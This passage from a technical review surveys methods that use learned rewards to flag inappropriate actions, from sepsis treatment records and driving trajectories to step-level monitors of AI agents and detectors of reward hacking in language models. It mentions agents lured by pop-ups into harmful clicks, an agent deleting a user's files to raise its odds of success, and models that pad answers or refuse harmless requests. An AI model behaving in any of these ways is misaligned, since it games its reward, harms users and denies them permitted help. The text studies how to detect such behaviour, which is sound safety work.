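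The method removed similar shares of patients across race, insurance, language and marital status, except that it removed Hispanic and Latino sepsis patients more often. Under the second reward, however, average losses among patients with low blood pressure were 0.0098 higher for Black patients than for White patients (p = 0.026), 0.0111 higher for patients on Medicaid than for those on Medicare (p = 0.0098), and 0.0138 higher for single patients than for married ones. The sepsis data showed no such differences, although the paper's introduction attributes the racial difference to sepsis.

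Bovenzi and colleagues conclude that Black patients would benefit more from consensus treatment. But the differences are only 0.5% to 0.7% of the reward's range, and they are in learned reward, not health.

### Why a flagged treatment may be sound

The score counts only the reward of the next state, although the IRL model assumes that doctors plan ahead. Suppose treatment X leads to rewards of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 over three steps, while treatment Y leads to 0.5 at each step. X has the higher total (1.8 versus 1.5), but the one-step score counts choosing X as a loss of 0.3.

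Consensus also defines what counts as an error. A doctor who adopted a better treatment before most colleagues would appear to give up reward each time. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a clear consensus and that a poor first fit could remove good data. They suggest repeating the first fit from several random starting points and removing only the patients who score badly every time. This would reduce random errors, but every fit would still treat as correct any mistake that most doctors make.

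Missing information can make a sound choice look wrong. Suppose that, among patients in the same state, a drug raises the expected reward by 0.5 for nine in ten and lowers it by 0.5 for the tenth, who has a heart condition that the data omit. If doctors recognise the patients with the condition and withhold the drug from them, the data contain only its good results. Withholding it then appears to reduce the expected reward by 0.5, although it prevented a reduction of that size. A helpful drug can also look harmful if doctors give it mostly to the sickest patients in a state, who often deteriorate anyway. The doctors who give it are then flagged.

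Bovenzi and colleagues added to the problem by filling in a normal value for any vital sign that nobody had yet measured. A doctor who noticed early that a patient was deteriorating could therefore appear to have treated a healthy patient.

Removal had no significant association with hospital death for either low blood pressure (p = 0.29) or sepsis (p = 0.51), so the data on deaths did not confirm the flags. If about 20% of the patients with low blood pressure died, a gap of about 2.3 percentage points between the two halves would have been significant, so a strong association is unlikely but a weak one is possible. Bovenzi and colleagues argue that death is a crude measure and suggest looking at length of stay or the return to normal vital signs. Patients with bad scores tended to end in states with lower rewards, but this is weak support for the flags because both numbers come from a learned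 reward. The study reports no review of the flagged cases by clinicians, which would have been the most direct test.

### Learning from rules about poor actions

*Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels individual actions as poor using rules written with clinical experts, rather than relying on consensus to define error. The more careful rule for sepsis gives an action one point for each of three bad signs in the next four-hour period: a rise in the SOFA score (a measure of organ failure), a rise in lactate to above 2, and a fall in mean blood pressure to below 65. It then groups patients with similar physiology and labels an action poor if its points exceed the group's average. This reduces the disadvantage to doctors whose patients were likely to deteriorate anyway.

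The rule still can't distinguish bad luck from bad treatment, because it labels each action by a single result. If a drug works 90% of the time and waiting works 50% of the time, the rule could label one dose in ten as poor and half the decisions to wait as acceptable.

Perera and colleagues use the labels to build three policies. The first copies the poor actions, the second imitates the remaining actions and avoids the poor ones, and the third chooses between the first two at random. They apply all three to the recorded states of other patients. They then use the Bradley-Terry penalty and a related term to train a reward that ranks the second policy's choices highest and the first policy's lowest.

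All three policies face the same recorded states, so comparing them cannot determine a constant added to the reward of every action in a state. Comparisons of answers to the same prompt have the same limitation, with one unknown constant per prompt. This is acceptable for flagging, which compares actions within a state, but riskier for planning, because a wrong constant could make a bad state attractive.

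Perera and colleagues tested the reward mainly by training a policy on it. On sepsis data from 12,305 patients, they estimate that mortality under this policy would be 11.87%, compared with 14.76% for the best earlier method and 21.36% for the doctors in the records. No patient received treatment chosen by the policy. The estimate comes from the relationship between expected return and death in old records, and the policy overlapped so little with the doctors' decisions that the effective sample was 860 decisions out of 37,915. The published margin of ±0.01 percentage points can't reflect that uncertainty. They left clinical trials to future work and didn't test whether doctors would agree with the labels on individual actions.

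### Scoring the steps of AI agents

AI agents that browse the web or run commands also make a series of decisions. Process reward models score each step instead of only the final result. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the term covers both models that estimate whether a step is correct and models that estimate the chance that the run will eventually succeed.

A chance of success is a value, so flagging an action requires calculating how much the action lowers it. A fixed threshold on the chance itself would flag a flawless step in a nearly hopeless task, and it may miss a step that lowers the chance by 0.3, from 0.9 to 0.6. *Know What You Don't Know* reports that leading process reward models often overestimate the chance of success. Subtracting the estimate after a step from the estimate before it cancels this error only if the error is equally large in both. The chance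 of success also doesn't measure safety, since an agent may improve its chances by deleting a user's files to free disk space.

Another approach rewards a step only if it matches what an expert did in the same situation. This is a crude form of likelihood, and *PRO-CUA* (2026) points out that it may penalise valid alternatives.

*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general-purpose models could choose the better of two responses at individual steps of agent tasks, where guessing scores 50%. The benchmark has 1,136 pairs from settings such as websites, driving, household tasks and travel planning. Its safety pairs involve pop-ups that lure an agent into a harmful click, and household actions that are dangerous in the situation shown.

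| Model | Perception | Planning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.4% | 69.6% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 73.2% | 39.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.3% | 71.2% | 22.4% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 52.8% | 47.8% | 51.9% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best overall average, at 61.6%. On safety, the three stronger models did worse than guessing and usually preferred the unsafe response. Part of the reason may be that Men and colleagues selected pairs that were moderately or very difficult for three small models. The models in the table date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

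*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen et al., 2026) tested newer models on 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs. Human experts labelled each step as correct, neutral or wrong. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched 81.6% of the labels but correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of runs. The two models examined most closely labelled steps correct too often and had the most trouble with neutral steps.

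The second figure matters more for flagging. Fan and colleagues' labelling rule counts every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong until the agent corrects that mistake. A judge can therefore match many labels by noticing that a run has gone badly, long after the step an evaluator would have wanted to stop.

To stop a harmful action, a system has to judge it before it runs. *ToolSafe* (2026) defines the task as using the user's request, the history so far and the available tools to decide whether a proposed action is unsafe. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier for this. It isn't a reward model, but its training data address a problem that reward models share. In each group of examples, three runs have the same history up to a risky step, then one takes the unsafe action, one refuses, and one finds a safe alternative. A fourth run uses the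 same tools harmlessly, so the classifier can't succeed by flagging every use of those tools.

StepGuard judged 95.7% of steps correctly on the first of ToolSafe's two test sets and 73.8% on the second, compared with 93.9% and 68.8% for GPT-5.4. When StepGuard guarded agents in two simulated environments, it reduced the average success rate of attacks by 77.3% and the agents' performance on legitimate tasks by 2.8 percentage points. The much lower score on the second test set suggests that results from one kind of risk may not carry over to another.

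### How many flags are correct

Most actions in ordinary use are appropriate, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 actions are inappropriate, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the appropriate ones. It would flag 585 actions, of which 495 would be appropriate.

| | Inappropriate | Appropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
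| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15%, are correct. In general, if p is the share of inappropriate actions, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags (the precision) is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

For half the flags to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing a detector here, because this one judges about 95% of actions correctly, while a system that never flags anything judges about 99% correctly. In a less extreme case from Zheng and colleagues' results, a guard called Qwen3-Guard averaged 75.6% accuracy on the two step-level tests, but its F1 score on one of them was 0.0, meaning it caught practically none of the unsafe actions there.

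In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a real example of the base-rate problem. They collected human labels for 5,634 steps taken by computer-operating agents, and about 500 of the steps were errors. The judge with the highest F1 score caught 43.0% of the errors, and 48.7% of its flags were correct, which works out at about 215 correct flags and 226 false ones. More than half of its flags were wrong even though it flagged only about 4% of the correct steps and errors were nine times as common as in the invented example. The benchmark deliberately favours hard cases, so the judge might do better on ordinary ones, but errors would probably also be rarer among them.

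### Setting the threshold and reviewing the flags

Where to set the threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a missed inappropriate action costs M and a false alarm costs F, flagging is worthwhile when the probability that the action is inappropriate exceeds

F / (F + M).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging is 1/21, or 4.8%. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 to separate good steps from bad ones, which would be right for flagging only if the two mistakes were equally bad. How bad a false alarm is also depends on what happens after the flag. A false alarm wastes a few minutes if it sends a case to a reviewer, but it could harm the patient if it automatically blocks a treatment.

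The formula takes a probability, but a learned reward gives a loss in arbitrary units. To convert the loss into a probability, experts can label a sample of actions as appropriate or inappropriate, and the evaluator can fit sigmoid(a × loss + b) to the labels. *WildReward* applies the same correction to differences in reward. Inappropriate actions must be as common in the sample as they are in practice, or the evaluator must correct for the difference. Suppose half the actions in the sample are inappropriate, and the fitted formula gives some action a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 1% of actions are inappropriate in practice, the odds become 4 to 99 and the probability 3.9%, so an evaluator with a threshold of 4.8% shouldn't flag the action.

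Calibration can also fail when the cases become harder. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) fitted a two-number correction of this kind to their company's judge of mathematical answers, using 1,024 labelled examples. On problems that the model being trained mostly got wrong, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. A hospital that starts admitting sicker patients would need to recheck the calibration.

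Human reviewers need a clear definition of an inappropriate action. *DreamGuard* (2026) marks the earliest action that would cause concrete harm and excludes actions that are merely sensitive or merely look unsafe. In a hospital, reviewers should also see the clinical notes, which may mention the heart condition missing from the model's data. When an action has a high loss but the reward is very uncertain, the evaluator can ask for a review without calling the action inappropriate.

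Reviewers should ideally make their own judgement before they see the system's. Fan and colleagues showed their annotators labels from three AI models as guidance, and pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps. When new annotators labelled 100 of the runs without this guidance, they agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the guidance introduced little bias, though bias would also make agreement lower without the guidance. Mixing unflagged cases in with flagged ones also prevents reviewers from assuming that every case contains a mistake.

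Reviewers need to check unflagged actions to estimate how many inappropriate ones the detector misses. In the example of 10,000 actions, reviewing all 585 flags would give the detector's precision, but a random sample of 1,000 unflagged actions would contain only about one of the ten missed ones. If the missed actions scored just below the threshold, reviewers can find more of them by sampling heavily there and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. But if a harmful action scores as excellent under the learned reward, the action's loss is close to zero, and only a broad random sample or an independent source, such as incident reports, is likely to reveal it.

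## Flagging unfamiliar behaviour, broken limits and exploited errors

A system can flag problems without measuring lost reward, by looking for behaviour that doesn't fit an agent's habits, actions that experts avoid even though they would increase reward, and answers that score highly because of a fault in the reward function.

### Trips that don't fit the usual pattern

Anomaly detection is the search for data that depart from an established pattern. In *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh and Iyengar (2019) learn this pattern as a reward from GPS recordings. The state contains the current position, the starting point and the time since departure, and the action is the velocity. They fit a maximum-entropy reward by comparing the real trips with artificial ones, generated by a policy that trains on the current estimate of the reward.

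The reward network has ten outputs, each trained on a different random resample of the trips, which makes it a cheap ensemble. The normality score of a step is

n(s, a) = (r̄(s, a) − μ) / σ,

where r̄ is the average of the ten outputs, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all the observations. If μ is 5 and σ is 2, a step with a reward of 0.5 scores −2.25. Averaging over the steps gives a score for the trip. The basic version flags anything that scores −2 or lower. A cautious version also requires the ten outputs to have a standard deviation of at most 1.5, so it raises a flag only when they roughly agree.

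Oh and Iyengar tested both versions on two public datasets that had no labelled anomalies, so they defined their own. From GeoLife's 182 people, they chose ten with many recorded trips and learned a reward for each. The anomalies were mostly other people's trips, plus some odd trips that they labelled by hand. For taxis in Porto, they learned one reward for all 442 drivers. They counted trips of more than 50 minutes as anomalies and cut off the ends of these trips so that they couldn't be identified by length. The table compares the results with those of the best baseline, a neural network that learns to reproduce ordinary trips and flags those it reproduces badly. Recall is the share of anomalies caught.

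| Method | GeoLife: precision | GeoLife: recall | GeoLife: F1 | Taxis: precision | Taxis: recall | Taxis: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 0.199 | 0.720 | 0.312 | 0.871 | 0.555 | 0.678 |
| Learned reward | 0.314 | 0.850 | 0.458 | 0.924 | 0.566 | 0.702 |
| Learned reward, cautious | 0.353 | 0.840 | 0.495 | 0.936 | 0.534 | 0.680 |

The learned reward beats the baseline clearly on GeoLife and narrowly on the taxi data. Caution about uncertain scores helps on GeoLife but lowers F1 on the taxi data. The ten outputs should disagree most about unfamiliar trips, so this caution can suppress the flags the method is meant to raise. Oh and Iyengar also suggest passing uncertain cases to a person, which avoids this problem.

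The GeoLife figures are for a test in which 10% of the trips were anomalies. In a second test, with 5% anomalies, the cautious version's precision fell to 0.178. The published figures imply that this version flagged roughly one in six ordinary trips in the first test and one in five in the second.

The method can also show which part of a trip is unusual. On one trip with an unusual detour, the score dropped along the detour and recovered on the way back. But the score depends on the reward at each step, so potential shaping could move the low scores to other steps.

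### Unusual behaviour and misconduct

These tests measure how well the method finds unusual trips, but a person still has to decide whether an unusual trip is a bad one. A taxi driver who takes a passenger across town has done nothing wrong, nor has someone who visits a new place. *Intention-aware Hierarchical Diffusion Model for Long-term Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (2025) makes the decision a little easier by evaluating a trip's intermediate goals separately from the movements between them, so an odd destination and erratic driving can produce different warnings.

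The opposite error is to accept misconduct because it is common. Suppose 90% of drivers exceed the speed limit on some road. A maximum-entropy reward fitted to their choices is higher for speeding than for obeying the limit by ln(90/10), about 2.2, so law-abiding drivers get lower scores. Learning a separate reward for each driver doesn't help, because a habitual speeder would then be flagged for obeying the limit.

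Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard of harm from outside the learned reward. Their method, Trajectory-Reward Guided Adaptive Pretraining (TRAP), works in a driving simulator.

1. Add increasing amounts of noise to a competent driving policy, and fit a reward that gives the less noisy runs higher returns.
2. Label the runs that end in a crash or off the road.
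3. Cut runs short at random points but keep their labels, so that a classifier has to recognise danger before the crash.
4. Train DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the label from the sensor readings, the actions and the learned rewards.

The test used more than 14,000 simulated runs. Fixed rules, which were not used in training, labelled the runs for zigzagging, sudden braking, sharp turns, tailgating, and drifting between lanes. These labels don't mean that a run was dangerous. For example, the threshold for a sharp turn, a sideways acceleration of 0.8 m/s², comes from research on passenger comfort.

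TRAP had a precision of 0.754, a recall of 0.902 and an F1 of 0.822. Its AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous run gets a higher score than a random normal one, was 0.90. A recurrent neural network trained on the same crash labels had an F1 of 0.656 and an AUROC of 0.766. Isolation forest, a standard method that flags points that are easy to separate from the rest, had an F1 of 0.688.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the published figures imply that about 44% of the test runs were anomalous, so flagging every run would give an F1 of 0.61. TRAP also flagged about 23% of the normal runs. If only 1% of runs were anomalous, fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct.

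It is also unclear how much the learned reward contributes to TRAP's performance. The comparison includes no version of TRAP without the reward, and isolation forest, which uses neither a reward nor crash labels, did better under some kinds of sensor noise. With moderate ambient noise, for example, its F1 was 0.834, compared with 0.814 for TRAP.

Bastola and colleagues also reproduced the method of Oh and Iyengar. The method caught sudden braking but failed on nearly everything else, with an F1 of 0.411. Only 26.9% of its verdicts were correct, so reversing all of them would have made 73% correct. It may have failed because the expert runs used for training also contained anomalies, which a reward that explains those runs would treat as normal. An imperfect reproduction could also be the cause.

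### Learning what experts refuse to do

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) defines inverse constrained reinforcement learning as inferring from experts' demonstrations the implicit constraints they respect. The usual model gives each action a reward R(s, a) and a cost C(s, a). The experts maximise expected return while keeping expected total cost within a budget α. If α is 0, the constraint is a hard limit that no reward can justify breaking.

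*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents one of the earlier methods, which selects the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. Suppose three routes earn the same reward, and each of ten drivers takes one of the first two. If all three routes are allowed, the maximum-entropy model gives each driver's choice a probability of 1/3. Forbidding the third route raises that probability to 1/2 and makes the ten choices together about 58 times as likely.

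*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) develops a version of inverse constrained reinforcement learning for continuous states and random dynamics. The method needs expert runs and, unlike ordinary IRL, a known reward function.

1. Train a policy on the reward alone.
2. Compare its runs with the experts' runs, and raise the cost of features that are more common in the policy's.
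3. Retrain the policy on reward minus cost, and return to step 2.

The cost of an action is λ·φ(s, a), where φ lists the action's features and λ holds their weights. Without the technical details, the second step is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(F_policy − F_expert)),

where F is the average total of each feature per run and η sets the step size. If the policy enters some zone five times per run and the experts never do, the weight on entering it rises by 5η. The weights can't fall below zero, so a cost can only discourage an action. The output is a cost for every state and action, and an evaluator can flag any action whose cost exceeds a threshold.

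Baert and colleagues tested the policies on simulated robots whose true constraints ruled out the easiest way to earn reward, such as moving in the direction that suits the robot's body. With one setting of the entropy bonus, three of the five robots never broke a constraint, a fourth did so in 0.2% of time steps, and the fifth, a balancing pendulum, in 11%. These results are for newly trained policies, so they don't show how often the cost would correctly flag an action in someone else's records.

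### Mistaking the unvisited for the forbidden

Experts may avoid a state because it is forbidden or because it brings no reward. Baert and colleagues argue that ordinary IRL can't distinguish these cases, but a method that is given the reward can. Suppose the reward is the number of hours a patient's blood pressure stays in the target range. If doctors never exceed a certain dose of vasopressor, even though a higher dose would raise the pressure faster, they are giving up reward, which suggests a limit. They also don't prescribe eye drops for low blood pressure, but no limit is needed to explain that, because eye drops wouldn't raise it.

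The distinction depends on having the right reward. If the known reward leaves out the higher dose's side effects, an ordinary trade-off looks like a prohibition. In the three-route example, the drivers may avoid the third route because it is ugly, and the likelihoods would be the same as if it were prohibited.

Even with the right reward, the algorithm can forbid too much. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, trace this to the randomness that many training methods add to the policy. A random policy sometimes enters every state it can reach, so the algorithm can always separate it from the expert by penalizing every state the expert didn't visit. For example, if a kitchen robot learns from people making toast, who never open the fridge, the learned constraint may forbid opening it. An evaluator using that constraint would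 then flag anyone who opened the fridge to make a sandwich.

Their remedy is to use demonstrations of several tasks that share the same constraints. Someone who opens the fridge to make a sandwich shows that opening it is allowed, while nobody breaks a plate during any task, which suggests that breaking plates is forbidden. In simulated control tasks, this approach identified constraints that would be hard to learn from one task. But Kim and colleagues' proof that the constraint is unique requires as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, and each expert must have been able to get more reward by breaking the constraint. A hospital model with 200 states and four actions would need 800 such policies.

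Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, look for evidence closer to the demonstrations. Their algorithm uses safe expert runs to learn a model of how the system moves, then generates slightly different runs that would earn more reward under that model. It treats these runs as probable violations, on the grounds that an expert would have chosen them if they were allowed. It also uses the conditions for an optimum under constraints, which imply that if the expert doesn't make a small change that would increase the reward, a limit must be preventing it.

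In simulations, the method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets, and it needed no data from unsafe behaviour. This is valuable in areas such as driving, where collecting such data would mean causing crashes. However, the method assumes that the experts are locally optimal. If an expert has missed a better option, the algorithm wrongly infers that the option is forbidden and would flag anyone who chose it.

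Common misconduct also goes unflagged here. If the demonstrators regularly break a rule, violations appear in both the expert runs and the policy's runs, so the algorithm is unlikely to learn a penalty for them.

### Applying a learned limit to another agent

Traffic rules apply to every vehicle, and a cost function learned from one agent might likewise apply to others. Baert and colleagues tested this with a cost function learned on the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot. They used it, alongside each new agent's own reward, to train an ant with two disabled legs and a simple point robot rewarded for moving in a circle. In both cases, the cost function from the maximum causal entropy method led to slightly more reward and fewer violations than the one from a method based on ordinary maximum entropy. Two other methods did much worse.

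The result is encouraging because the bodies differed in both cases and the point robot also had a different reward. But training an agent under a cost is a lenient test of that cost. If the agent can earn its reward in a permitted area, training won't show that the cost wrongly forbids five other areas. An evaluator who used the cost to flag recorded actions would notice at once, because agents that used those areas would trigger false alarms. The constraints were also simple. Baert and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks often just forbid certain locations, and a forbidden location is the same for every body.

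Other limits depend on what the agent can physically do. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods approximate the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure can no longer be avoided, instead of the failures. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second is 30 metres from a wall. A truck that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, so it will crash, while a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs only 25 metres. A limit learned from trucks would wrongly flag the car, and one learned from cars would not flag the truck until it could no longer stop in time.

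Such a limit is useful for agents with the same dynamics because it can trigger an alarm while the vehicle is still moving towards the wall. For transfer to agents with different dynamics, the paper suggests learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and keeping only the restrictions common to all of them. This reduces false alarms, but in the example it would fail to flag the truck that is bound to hit the wall, because the same position is safe for the car.

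### Reconstructing what training rewarded

A language model is reward hacking when it exploits faults in the reward it trains on. This earns it a high score, so looking for low scores won't find the problem. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead try to find out which features of an answer the training rewarded, using only answers from the trained model and its predecessor.

They start from a standard result for training with a penalty on moving away from the predecessor. If π₀ is the predecessor and π is the best policy for reward R, then

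π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between those answers. Suppose training raises the probability of a padded answer from 1% to 4% and leaves a concise answer at 10%. With β = 1, the log-ratios are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for the padded answer and 0 for the concise one. The padded answer has the higher reconstructed reward even though the model still gives the concise one more often, because the formula measures how much training changed each answer's probability.

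A separate network learns this reward, R, by training to identify which of five answers to a prompt came from the trained model. The other four came from the predecessor. The network gives each answer a probability equal to exp(R) divided by the sum of exp(R) over all five. If the trained model's answer has a reward of 2 and the others have 0, the network gives it a probability of 65%.

Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and known rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, although in their introduction they describe it as at least 0.89 in every case. They also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. In blind comparisons with the original models, GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, so the two sets of models were nearly equal.

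### Marking the features behind hacked answers

The next stage splits the reward into parts that people can inspect. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal state as a few active features from a large dictionary, turns the reward into a sum of contributions:

R(x, y) ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + constant,

where fᵢ is how active feature i is and ωᵢ is its effect on the reward. Beigi and colleagues then take answers already known to be hacked and compute an index for each feature:

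Hᵢ = (average contribution on hacked answers − average contribution overall) / standard deviation overall.

A feature is marked if its average contribution on hacked answers is positive and its index, Hᵢ, is above 2. For example, a feature that usually contributes 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 1.1 on hacked answers has an index of (1.1 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 3. A new answer's hacking score is the sum of the contributions from its marked features.

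For models that had learned to write long answers, the method marked 22 features, which fell into groups such as restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For overcautious models, it marked 19, including stock refusals and hedging. The next table shows the hacking score's AUROC for separating hacked answers from others.

| Kind of hacking | Threshold on the original reward | Hand-made rule | IR³ |
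|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic over-optimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Beigi and colleagues summarise the results as 0.86 to 0.91 for IR³ against 0.58 to 0.79 for thresholds on the proxy reward, but the second range includes the hand-made rules. The threshold alone achieved 0.68 to 0.72. The improvement is large either way, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because IR³ learns from labelled hacked answers and the threshold does not. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labelled answers would have been a more informative baseline.

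Changing the marked features gives better evidence that they matter. When Beigi and colleagues retrained an overcautious model with a penalty on those features, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

The method needs about 100 to 500 known hacked answers, so somebody must already have noticed the problem. Examples of padding give no basis for marking a feature for flattery. If most of the hacked answers concern medicine, features of ordinary medical writing will be more active in them than in answers overall, and the method may mark those too. A statistical test rules out chance as the explanation for the marked features, but not a difference in subject matter. Comparing hacked and sound answers to the same prompts would be a better check.

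Faults that the predecessor already had are harder to find. If both models flatter users equally often, the log-ratio gives flattery no extra reward. The method can't flag a feature that the reconstructed reward doesn't contain, whatever examples it uses.
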